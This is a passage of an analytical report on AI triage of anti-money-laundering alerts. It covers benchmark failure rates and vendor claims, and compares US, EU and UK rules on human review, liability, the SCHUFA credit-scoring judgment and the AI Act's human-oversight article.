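All 14 models failed the same 24 of the 79 cases. Even a bank that knew which model to trust on each case would have passed only 55, or 70%. This weakens the case for having one model check another's work, because the second model would often fail on the same cases.

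The reference answers came from human analysts, who can be wrong. If the benchmark had taken the decisions of TD Bank's investigators as correct, a model that escalated one of the bank's "jewels" alerts would have been marked wrong. The analysts may have made the mistake in some of the 24 cases, and a panel of investigators who had seen neither answer could check. But human error is unlikely to explain most of the gap. If the analysts were right 90% of the time, a perfect model would match them in 90% of cases, well above 65%.

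With only 79 cases, the ranking is uncertain. A pass rate of 43% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, which is more than the gap between first and fifth place. Comparisons between the models are somewhat more reliable than that margin suggests, because all of them were tested on the same cases, but the three-point gap between the two Gemini models amounts to two or three cases.

Bretton's commercial interest could have affected the design in either direction. Bretton might want AI to look capable because it sells AI for this task. But it also competes with banks' direct use of general-purpose models, and low scores for those models make a specialist service look necessary. The results cover general-purpose models on Bretton's cases. They do not show how Bretton's own product would have performed, or how often a human analyst would have passed under the same rule.

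### Other tests of AI on financial crime

A second company found a similar error rate on a different task. Cove Labs, an AI evaluation company, tested models from four leading providers on 110 expert-written fraud scenarios. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Best LLMs gets 1 in 3 financial crime risk ratings wrong*, reports that even the best got a third of the risk ratings wrong. Written scenarios are much less messy than real bank data, so one might have expected higher scores.

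Academic researchers have focused more on how to build such systems. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, propose a triage method that limits a language model to evidence it can cite. The system first collects the relevant policy, the customer's background, the reason for the alert and the connected transactions. The model must then list evidence for suspicion separately from contradictory or missing evidence.

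Finally, the system changes a small detail and runs the case again. If the nurse's $5,000 came from an employer instead of a stranger, for example, the case for escalation should weaken, and the explanation should mention the employer. If neither changes, the model's stated reasons probably did not determine its answer. Torres and colleagues conclude that systems of this kind can give investigators practical support and still meet traceability requirements. The check is good at exposing explanations unrelated to the decision, but it tests only consistency. A model that had learned to treat "jewels" as reassuring could pass it every time.

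*AMLBench* (2026), a different benchmark with a similar name, tests whether AI agents can trace money through real incidents on blockchains, the public ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. The agent starts with a few clues and a time window. It runs one search per round, keeping a history of the results, and then submits the transfers it has selected as relevant. The researchers keep the instructions and tools the same and change only the language model. A list of transfers is easier to mark than a judgement of suspicion, so the test avoids some of the problems with human reference answers. But tracing known criminal money comes later in the process than first-line review, in which reviewers are still deciding whether an alert points to a crime.

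In another design, the analyst runs the investigation and asks the model questions. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) describes an assistant for staff who check customers' backgrounds. It ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now well behind the best. The assistant is instructed to cite data from the bank's database, avoid speculation and point out missing information, and the analyst can see which tools it used. The model may not follow these instructions, but an analyst who can see the underlying records is more likely to notice when it doesn't.

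All of these designs rely on a person who can tell when the output is wrong. Karataev (2026), in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, argues that this skill now matters more in compliance than getting information faster. The benchmark results suggest that errors will be hard to spot. A record that includes the right warning signs with reasons to dismiss them is more persuasive than one that omits them, and a reviewer with five minutes may accept those reasons.

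### Who signs the result

Vendors divide the work at the point of escalation. In the product announcement *Introducing Bretton AI Horizon*, Rogers (2026) assigns high-volume first-line reviews to AI and says complex second-level investigations need people. Bretton AI also reports that, for a client called Meso, software closes clear false positives and passes decisions about risk to the human team.

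Deciding that an alert is a clear false positive is itself a judgement about risk, and models often got it wrong in the benchmark. Bretton AI's sales page, *AI-native managed services for AML*, also advertises quality control on 100% of cases, compared with 5–15% at a typical outsourcing firm. That would be a real advantage if people did the checking, but the shared failures in Bretton's own benchmark would be a reason to doubt checks done by another model.

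For another client, Bretton AI reports that escalations from first-line review fell by about 95%. With the same alerts, a team that used to escalate 1,000 cases would now escalate 50. If more than 50 of the original 1,000 needed a senior analyst, the new process must be missing some. The client may well have been escalating far too many cases, but the 95% drop alone can't show that. To find out, the bank's senior analysts would have to fully investigate a sample of the cases that no longer reach them.

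A person usually signs the reports that a bank files. According to Sanction Scanner, the compliance officer decides whether to file and is personally liable for that decision. When software closes an alert, there may be no sign-off beyond a log entry, although the bank is still accountable for the closure. The responsible officer also does not necessarily control what the software flags. At TD Bank, that officer relied on a subordinate to approve changes to the monitoring rules and generally did not review the approvals.

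## What financial regulators require when screening is automated

Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom hold a bank responsible for a missed report, whether the error was an employee's or a program's. None of the three has a general rule requiring a person to read every alert. Their rules differ on which decisions must involve a person and on who besides the bank may be held responsible for a wrong one.

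### The US duties to report and to block

Section 1020.320 of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires banks to file suspicious activity reports within 30 days, or within 60 days if they cannot identify a suspect. If a crime is still under way and needs immediate attention, the bank must also telephone law enforcement.

Under the FFIEC manual, the 30-day period for filing a suspicious activity report begins once the bank knows, or has reason to suspect, that the activity meets the reporting standard. An alert alone does not start the period. This rule is workable when an analyst reviews the alert, but how it applies is less clear when the review is automated.

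In the example of the nurse who received $6,000 and $5,000 in one week, a language model reviews the alert on 1 March and closes it because the amounts are modest. Its note records that the money went abroad the next day and that the nurse has no known connection to the country. On 1 September an auditor reopens the file and finds the activity suspicious. If the reporting period starts with the auditor's finding, the report is due on 1 October. If the model's note already gave the bank reason to suspect, the report was due on 31 March. The regulation does not mention software, so either reading is possible, but a bank would struggle to argue that it lacked facts in its own records. Clearing a case despite its warning signs was a common mistake in Bretton AI's benchmark.

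FinCEN reserves its large civil penalties for wilful violations, which it interprets to include reckless disregard. A bank is therefore unlikely to pay much for an honest mistake about one alert, but it could if it ignores repeated warnings about a filter. On 3 August 2026 FinCEN imposed a $125 million penalty on UBS Financial Services for wilful violations. This was its largest penalty on a broker-dealer, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

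Sanctions law is stricter. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can penalise a bank for a prohibited payment even if the bank did not know, and had no reason to know, that it was prohibited. Under most sanctions programmes, the maximum penalty for each violation is more than $370,000 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater. OFAC's enforcement guidelines usually lead to a lower penalty. For a prohibited payment of $100,000, the calculation would start at $50,000 if the bank disclosed the breach itself and OFAC did not consider it egregious.

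A small error in screening software can lead to a sanctions settlement. In 2019, Apple paid $466,912 to settle with OFAC after its screening tool failed to match "SIS DOO", a developer in its records, with "SIS d.o.o." on the sanctions list.

A bank can run a reasonable money-laundering filter, miss some reportable cases and still comply with the law. Under sanctions rules, every prohibited payment that the filter lets through is a violation, and evidence of careful testing only reduces the penalty. Since April 2024, the US Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) has had ten years to bring a case, up from five, so a threshold that a bank sets today could still lead to an enforcement case in the mid-2030s.

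### New York's annual certification

New York also requires a bank's board or a senior officer to sign a certification by 15 April each year that, to the best of their knowledge, the bank's monitoring and sanctions filtering programmes meet the state's requirements. This rule, Part 504 of the state's banking regulations, covers state-chartered banks and state-licensed New York branches of foreign banks.

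Those requirements are unusually concrete. The bank must identify every source of relevant data and test its monitoring from end to end, including how it codes transactions and whether the data reach the software intact. It must also document its thresholds, the assumptions behind them, and which individuals decide whether an alert leads to a report. If software closes alerts, the bank would have to explain in the same documentation who is responsible for the closures.

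End-to-end testing might have exposed the gaps in TD Bank's monitoring, but TD Bank is a national bank, so Part 504 did not apply to it.

Directors certify only "to the best of their knowledge," which weakens the certification by protecting a director who never heard about a fault. The certification still gives directors a reason to ask for test results before they sign, and it gives staff a yearly occasion to put problems in writing.

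### The Treasury's proposed programme rule

Besides filing reports, a US bank must run an anti-money-laundering programme. FinCEN proposed new rules for these programmes on 7 April 2026. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) separates "establishing" a programme, which means designing it, from "maintaining" it, which means carrying it out. If a bank has established its programme properly, FinCEN would generally take enforcement action only over a "significant or systemic failure" to maintain it.

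Automation makes that distinction hard to apply. When a tired analyst wrongly closes one alert, the failure is isolated. When software wrongly closes an alert because it has learned to treat the word "jewels" as a sign of low risk, it will probably do the same to every similar alert, so even one mistake may be evidence of a systemic fault. But a bank may have chosen a closing threshold knowing that about 20 of the 4,000 alerts it closes each month will need action. Those 20 result from the design, and the bank could defend them by arguing that it accepted them to move staff to riskier customers, which the proposal encourages.

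It is uncertain whether an auditor could object to such a threshold. The proposal would require auditors to use objective criteria and not substitute their own subjective judgement for the bank's. But anyone who rereads closed alerts to find what a filter missed has to judge whether those alerts were suspicious. A bank could resolve this conflict by writing down its standard for suspicion in advance and having auditors apply it without seeing the software's output.

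When deciding whether to act against a bank, FinCEN's director would also consider whether the bank uses innovative tools, such as AI, that demonstrate its programme's effectiveness. Buying a tool does not by itself demonstrate effectiveness, but banks may still read this factor as encouragement to automate.

The bank would have to designate a compliance officer who is in the United States and accessible to regulators. Staff abroad could still do some of the work, but existing rules mostly prevent the bank from sharing suspicious activity reports with them.

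None of this is in force. According to K2 Integrity, a consultancy, the final rules would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issues them, in December 2027 at the earliest, if it adopts the proposal unchanged. The other federal banking agencies have proposed matching rules, with the Federal Reserve the last to do so, on 7 July. Morrison Foerster still described them all as proposals on 26 October. FinCEN has since proposed a separate rule on customer checks. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) reports that this rule would make permanent an exemption under which banks need not identify a company's owners again each time the company opens another account. The exemption saves work, but it also removes a chance to notice that the owners have changed.

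### What SR 26-2 changed

US supervisors also advise banks on how to test their statistical models. From 2011 their main guidance was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. A 2021 statement, SR 21-8, dealt with anti-money-laundering systems. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced both with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

| | SR 11-7 | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
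| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that turns data into estimates | Only a complex one; fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them are excluded |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Who validates it | People with a degree of independence from its developers | Rigour matters more than the organisation chart |
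| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded as "novel and rapidly evolving" |
| Money-laundering systems | Separate statement from 2021 | No separate statement |

The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It contains no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it. The agencies can still act if poor model management leads to legal violations or unsafe practices.

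The federal model guidance, SR 26-2, covers only some anti-money-laundering software. It applies to a machine-learning model that scores alerts. It probably does not apply to TD Bank's fixed $10,000 rule, and Stout, a consultancy, advises banks that basic alert thresholds of this kind may no longer need full model risk treatment. It also excludes a language model that investigates alerts and recommends closing them, because that model is generative. A bank could use all three in one process and have federal model guidance for only the machine-learning model that scores alerts.

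Because fixed rules are excluded, a bank that now classes its rules as "not models" might stop sending them to validators. That would be awkward, since TD Bank's failures were mostly in its rules and the data they covered, and internal validators were among those who objected. A bank could also conclude that a rule is a model, since using statistics to choose its threshold arguably means there is a statistical theory behind it. Stout expects examiners to want a documented reason for the classification either way.

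The guidance leaves out generative AI without approving it. The agencies say a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools that the guidance does not cover. Many of the principles would transfer easily to these tools, such as comparing outputs with later outcomes, watching for deterioration, and having the model examined by experts with enough standing to force a change. The principles also apply to products from vendors who will not share their code or data.

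Any system that closes alerts is hard to check against later events, because a bank rarely learns what happened in cases nobody investigated. FinCEN says it shares the industry's concerns about applying model risk principles to anti-money-laundering programmes and plans to work on them with the banking agencies.

### The EU's list of decisions that need a person

EU law is more specific about where a person must intervene. Article 76(5) of the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation (2024/1624), set out in the European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024), lets banks adopt decisions produced by automated processes, including AI. The software may use only data that the bank obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer due diligence, the checks a bank makes on its customers' identities and account activity. Certain decisions also need "meaningful human intervention" to ensure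 they are accurate and appropriate.

| Automated decision | Does Article 76(5) require human intervention? |
|---|---|
| Accept or refuse a new customer | Yes |
| Keep or drop an existing customer | Yes |
| Carry out or refuse a one-off transaction for someone without an account | Yes |
| Increase or reduce the checks on a customer | Yes |
| Move an alert up or down the queue | Not listed |
| Close an alert and change nothing else | Not listed |

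The listed decisions mostly affect customers directly, so the list protects people from false positives, in which software wrongly flags them. A false negative does not harm the customer, who may be a launderer and is unlikely to complain. For closed alerts, the EU relies on the general duties to monitor customers and report suspicions.

The boundary is less clear in practice. If a bank's software closes three alerts on the nurse and then automatically lowers the nurse's risk rating, the bank will check the account less often. Lowering the rating therefore reduces the extent of due diligence and requires human involvement, even though closing the alerts did not.

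Customers may also obtain an explanation of an automated decision and challenge it, except in relation to a report of suspicion to the authorities. The exception prevents a bank from tipping off a launderer, but it also applies to innocent customers whom the bank has reported by mistake. Human intervention is still required in these cases, and the reviewer's judgement may be the only check on the software before a customer loses an account because of a reported suspicion.

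Article 76 does not define "meaningful". The ICO's criteria for human involvement, such as the authority to change a decision, are a reasonable guide. The General Data Protection Regulation's limits on automated decisions also apply.

The article applies from 10 July 2027, and until then banks follow national laws based on older directives. From 2028 the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) will directly supervise about 40 large financial groups. The regulation also requires AMLA to write guidelines on how banks monitor customers and transactions, and those guidelines will influence automated monitoring well beyond the groups it supervises directly.

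Article 18 of the regulation also bars a bank from outsourcing the approval of its criteria for detecting suspicious activity or the decision on a customer's risk profile. A company that sells first-line alert reviews could run the software in the EU, but the bank would have to approve the criteria itself, so it would need someone who understands them.

### Personal accountability in the United Kingdom

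The UK puts more weight on named individuals. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016, people in the most senior posts need a regulator's approval before they start, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. One of these posts is the money laundering reporting officer, who oversees the bank's controls against money laundering. The bank must also make a senior manager responsible for its policies against financial crime generally.

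If a bank breaks a rule, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) can take action against the senior manager responsible for that area. But the regulator must prove that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach.

In 2023 the PRA used the regime to fine Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620 over the bank's disastrous move to a new computer system in 2018. The regulator found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly managed and supervised its main supplier. By the same reasoning, a manager who accepts a vendor's word that its alert filter works, without asking for a test of the alerts the filter closes, would struggle to show that they had taken reasonable steps.

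Firms are fined too, usually much more heavily. In October 2024 the FCA fined Starling Bank about £29 million for failings in its financial crime controls. Since 2017 the bank's automated screening had checked customers against only a fraction of the names on the sanctions list.

UK financial regulators have so far preferred to apply existing rules to AI instead of writing special ones. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, defended this in December 2025, saying the technology changes every three to six months, according to Insurance Business' *Generative AI poses governance dilemma for financial services, new report warns*. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, described the Bank's approach as "technology-agnostic" in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee on 1 April 2026. Breeden (2026) wrote in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that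 the Bank was keeping that approach under review.

### The dispute over reviewing every output

Within three months, Breeden sounded less sure that the existing rules would be enough. By then, regulators and banks had begun to question whether a person could usefully check everything AI produces.

Much of the early pressure came from firms. In February 2026, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that industry participants had told the Bank of England that traditional controls were under strain as generative and agentic AI moved into core processes. The same month, members of a consortium that advises the Bank and the FCA debated whether human review was still sufficient. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), one member thought that errors might become hard to detect from a system's outputs,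 and that firms would then have to monitor its components in real time. The Bank's later minutes show that in June members suggested testing systems with unexpected inputs where human review was impractical. These views are not official policy. They came from individuals, most of them from banks and technology companies that would save money by employing fewer reviewers.

Some officials went further. In May 2026 the trade publication Risk.net reported, in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, that executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, considered it inadequate to manage generative AI by having people oversee individual outputs. Firms should instead make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as they would have done before AI. (An earlier version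 of the article named IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, instead of the FSB.)

In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said that existing frameworks had not anticipated autonomous agents and that having a human in the loop for all their actions was "unlikely to be realistic". Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, saw a potential shift after the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough. Breeden was talking about agents that trade in financial markets or make payments for consumers, which may act many times a second or for very small sums. Closing a money-laundering alert is slower and happens less often, so the speech only weakly supports removing people from that job.

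The case for making someone responsible for the whole process is still strong where the danger is a missed crime. Someone who reviews outputs one at a time sees only what the software produced, so nobody reviewing individual alerts at TD Bank could have noticed how many transactions the software never examined. Finding that kind of fault takes someone whose job covers the data feeds, the rules and the closed alerts.

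However, someone responsible for a whole process can end up with no particular duties within it. TD Bank also had an officer in charge of its programme, and the gaps lasted for years. Process-level responsibility is worth little without specific duties, such as sampling closed alerts every month and stopping automatic closure when misses exceed a preset limit.

The FSB's consultation report, published on 10 June, treated human approval of every decision as one of several forms of oversight, suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, such as when approving a health insurance claim. It also recommended that firms track how often reviewers override the system, investigate those who approve everything, and reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions. The FSB said that firms and individuals "retain ultimate accountability" even where machines do most of the monitoring.

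Losing a bank account is more like the insurance example than like a trade. The customer may be unable to receive wages or pay rent, and another bank may be wary of someone whose last account was closed. Good average performance does little to help that customer. If a bank's software closed 60 accounts a month and was right 98% of the time, it would wrongly close about 14 accounts a year. An audit of one closure in ten would find one or two of them, after the customers had already lost their accounts.

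Reviewing these cases would also take relatively little time. At an hour each, the 60 closures would take 60 hours a month, compared with 1,250 hours for a first review of 10,000 alerts. The argument that people cannot keep up with the alerts therefore hardly applies to the closures.

A reviewer can also ask the customer for information that the software does not have. US regulators made this easier on 2 September 2026 by confirming that banks may ask about the purpose of a transaction or the source of funds, and may tell a customer that a closure relates to suspected fraud. Morrison Foerster notes that banks still must not reveal that they have filed a suspicious activity report. If the nurse can produce the receipt for a car, a five-minute call may prevent a wrongful closure.

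Some people in finance want to keep at least some human involvement for similar reasons. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reports concern about false positives in fraud detection and quotes Bhavi Mehta of the consultancy Bain, who warns that firms without control over AI outputs could face significant liability.

Case-level review can become a formality. A reviewer who receives a fluent summary of the evidence against a customer may close the account as readily as the software would have. Reviewers need the original records, enough time, and the freedom to refuse a closure without justifying each refusal to a manager who is counting them. The risk of a formality is a reason to design the review well and measure it. Without review, the customer could only complain afterwards, perhaps without an explanation in cases of reported suspicion.

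A person should decide each account closure, because the harm falls on an identifiable customer and there are few closures. When software closes alerts, someone should be responsible for the process and for sampling its results, because reviewing every alert would cancel the work saved by automation.

### Who answers for one wrongly closed alert

Suppose the nurse's account really was being used to launder money, and software closed the alert without anyone reading it. The bank filed no report, and the police discovered the scheme a year later.

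| | Who answers for the missed report | Which individuals may also have to answer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The bank, to FinCEN and its banking supervisor | The compliance officer, if personally at fault |
| New York state-regulated bank | The bank, also to the state regulator | Directors or officers who certified the system despite knowing of the fault |
| European Union, from 10 July 2027 | The bank, to its national supervisor or AMLA | The compliance officer and the board member responsible for compliance, as national law provides |
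| United Kingdom | The bank, to the FCA | The money laundering reporting officer or another responsible senior manager, if they failed to take reasonable steps |

The software vendor does not appear in any of the rows. The bank may be able to sue the vendor under their contract, but the regulators' case is against the bank.

US regulators rarely hold individuals liable, but they sometimes do. Thomas Haider, the former chief compliance officer of the money-transfer company MoneyGram, agreed in 2017 to pay $250,000 and to stay out of compliance work at money transmitters for three years. FinCEN had accused him of failing to run an effective compliance programme and to ensure that the company filed reports. The alleged failures spanned years, and a single closed alert would be very unlikely to lead to a similar case.

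Automation changes the legal position of junior staff most in the UK. Under section 330 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a bank employee who has reasonable grounds to suspect money laundering and does not report it can go to prison for up to five years. An analyst who read the nurse's file and ignored clear warning signs could have committed a crime, though staff the bank had not trained have a defence. If software closes the file unread, no analyst has received the information, and it is hard to see whom the offence would cover. Any personal responsibility then lies with the senior managers who approved or oversaw the filter, and the regulator must show what they should reasonably have done.

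For the managers, the useful evidence would be ordinary paperwork showing who chose the closing threshold, what the last sample of closed alerts found, and whether anyone had reported a problem with transfers like the nurse's. If the sample had found nothing and nobody had complained, the managers would probably have a good defence, and the bank might also escape a penalty. If an employee had reported the problem six months earlier and the filter had stayed on, both would be in much more trouble.

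If the software had instead closed an innocent nurse's account, the nurse could claim human intervention under Article 76(5) in the EU. In the UK, the nurse could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the bank to pay compensation. US anti-money-laundering rules give the nurse no comparable right to have a person reconsider the decision.

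## The SCHUFA judgment: when a score counts as the decision

On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a score can itself count as the decision. The German credit agency SCHUFA had said that it only supplied scores and that its business partners made the decisions. Arguments of this kind matter because a customer's right to have a person reconsider an automated decision gives little protection if the company can answer that a person made the decision in the first place.

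### The refused loan

SCHUFA tells businesses how likely a consumer is to repay a debt. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts that the person will behave as others in the group have. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerns a woman, OQ, who was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her.

OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to say which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. In 2018, OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which rejected the complaint in 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

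### Article 22 and the Court's reasoning

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The Court reads this as a prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it. There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards.
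- The person has explicitly consented.

Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

The prohibition has three conditions, and the Court found that SCHUFA's score met them all. First, there must be a "decision". The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble says a decision may include "a measure", and the Court considered this broad enough to cover a calculated probability. Second, the decision must be solely automated. Software had produced the score, so it easily met this condition. The Court applied the condition to the score, not to what the lender did with it, so a loan officer's involvement made no difference.

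The third condition is a significant effect on the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. The CJEU concluded that a score with such a "determining role" significantly affects the person, and that producing the score is an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

The Court also considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain its score. The lender might have to explain the refusal but generally couldn't, because it would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. OQ could therefore be unable to get the reasons from either company.

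The judgment did not establish that SCHUFA had broken the law. A German provision on credit scoring might have authorised the scores. The Wiesbaden court doubted that this provision was compatible with the GDPR, and the CJEU left the question to that court.

### How far the ruling reaches

The score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it (Verfassungsblog, 2023). If one lender almost always follows a score and another treats it as one factor among several, the same score could be a decision about the first lender's applicants but not about the second's. The agency may not know how each lender uses its scores. It could ask lenders to promise not to rely heavily on them, but a promise would not change what lenders actually do.

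SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, whereas many banks and public agencies score cases themselves. The Court's point about missing information is weaker in those cases, because the organisation that refuses the applicant also holds the details of the score, but its point about the score's determining role applies equally. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, the city's data protection commissioner drew a wider lesson on the day of the judgment, comparing credit agencies with AI systems that organisations use to prepare decisions.

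### How to tell who decided

The Court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes "strong". An organisation can still collect evidence to help show that its reviewers make the decisions, and it has reason to, because the GDPR requires it to be able to demonstrate compliance.

The most direct evidence is how often reviewers depart from the score, but an overall rate can mislead. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications, of which 1,000 have low scores. Staff refuse 900 applicants with good scores, for reasons such as an unstable income, and approve 10 with low scores. Their overall departure rate of 9.1% suggests independent judgement, even though they approved only 1% of applicants with low scores, which is close to the situation in the SCHUFA case. The lender should therefore calculate the rate separately for unfavourable scores.

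A 1% departure rate could also mean that the scores are good. To check, the lender could give experienced staff 200 of the low-score files with the scores removed. If they approved 30, or 15%, staff would have approved about 150 of the 1,000 applicants without the score, compared with the 10 who got loans. The score would then be turning most of those approvals into refusals. If they approved only two, staff would have refused nearly all of the applicants even without the score. This evidence might not satisfy a court, because the CJEU looked at how often refusals followed low scores and did not ask whether banks would have refused without them.

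Other evidence can show whether reviewers could realistically have departed from the score:

- **Authority.** If a reviewer can accept a score with one click but needs a manager's signature to reject it, the authority to disagree exists mostly on paper.
- **Information.** A reviewer who sees only the score has no basis for disagreeing with it. One who also sees bank statements and the applicant's explanation does.
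- **Time.** Someone who completes 400 files in an eight-hour day spends 72 seconds on each. That may be enough to compare two dates of birth, but not to read a year of transactions.

The review also has to come before the decision takes effect. Someone who looks at a case only after the applicant complains provides a safeguard but did not make the original decision. When a filter rejects applications that nobody reads, the departure rate is zero by design.

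### What the company has to explain

OQ wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. The Court dealt with a similar request in a second case, on 27 February 2025. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes an Austrian mobile phone operator that refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet later gave the customer information indicating that her credit was very good.

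The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A company can't satisfy this by handing over a formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell the customer how much different data would have changed the result. For example, the company might say that she would have passed if her last missed payment had been three years ago instead of one.

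If the explanation would reveal a trade secret, the company must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. SCHUFA could therefore no longer refuse OQ's request just by citing trade secrecy.

This standard is hard to meet when a language model does the triage, because the explanation it generates for rejecting an application may not be the real reason. Changing one detail and rerunning the case, as Torres and colleagues propose, would give better evidence.

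The right to an explanation covers automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22. If a company successfully claims that a human reviewer made the decision, the customer can't use this ruling to demand an explanation of the software. This gives companies a reason to add a nominal reviewer and authorities a reason to check what the reviewer does.

### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

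The UK has moved away from the EU's approach. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a change from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. An organisation must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data such as health records.

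The Act also defines when a decision is solely automated, which the EU's Article 22 does not. A decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This wording appears in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the part of the Data Protection Act that covers law enforcement, and Article 22A applies the same test more generally. Anyone assessing the involvement under Article 22A must also consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which includes scoring people. UK courts do not have to follow the SCHUFA judgment, because it came after the UK left the EU, but this provision raises the same question.

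If the human reviewer is only nominal, the decision is therefore unlawful in the EU unless an exception applies. In the UK, it is often lawful, but the organisation has probably failed to provide the safeguards because it believed a person was deciding.

The ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) helps organisations work out whether a decision falls under the new rules. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. This is unsurprising, since the Act does not specify how much involvement is meaningful.

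### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 22 concerns how an organisation made a particular decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns the design of the software. The European Commission's *Article 14* says that high-risk AI systems must allow human oversight. *EU AI Act human oversight* counts five things that this oversight must make possible. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
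- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

The AI Act is unusual among laws in naming a single cognitive bias, automation bias. It requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to enable reviewers to be aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, doubt that this requirement will achieve much. The bias also depends on reviewers' working conditions, which the provider often doesn't control. The organisation that uses the system has separate duties to give its reviewers competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. A provider could show an inspector an on-screen warning, but that would not prove that reviewers can resist the bias, which has to be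 tested by experiment.

Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it a few days beforehand because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) keeps the article's wording but delays it until 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, and until 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of EU product safety law.

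A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. A lender could therefore keep using a 2026 scoring model for years without having to comply with Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

### Are these systems high-risk?

Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk if it has one of the uses listed in Annex III, or if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under the laws in Annex I and needs an outside safety assessment. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "high-risk", which covers any software that overlooks a dangerous side effect or a money launderer.

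According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list in Annex III of the AI Act is exhaustive, and requiring a human reviewer does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose. A provider can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) note that the guidelines are not binding and that only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

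SCHUFA's scoring software is clearly high-risk under the AI Act, provided that it counts as AI. Annex III lists systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals, and the exemption from high-risk status does not apply because such scoring is a form of profiling.

Drug-report triage is not on the list. The closest entries cover access to public healthcare, health insurance pricing, and the sorting of emergency calls and patients. Triage software for side-effect reports may protect patients, but that does not make it a safety component under the Act, because EU medicines law is not among the product laws in Annex I. Medical device law is in Annex I, and a tool that used the same reports to advise a doctor on one patient's treatment might be a medical device and therefore high-risk. A tool for ordinary triage of reports in a safety department is probably neither.

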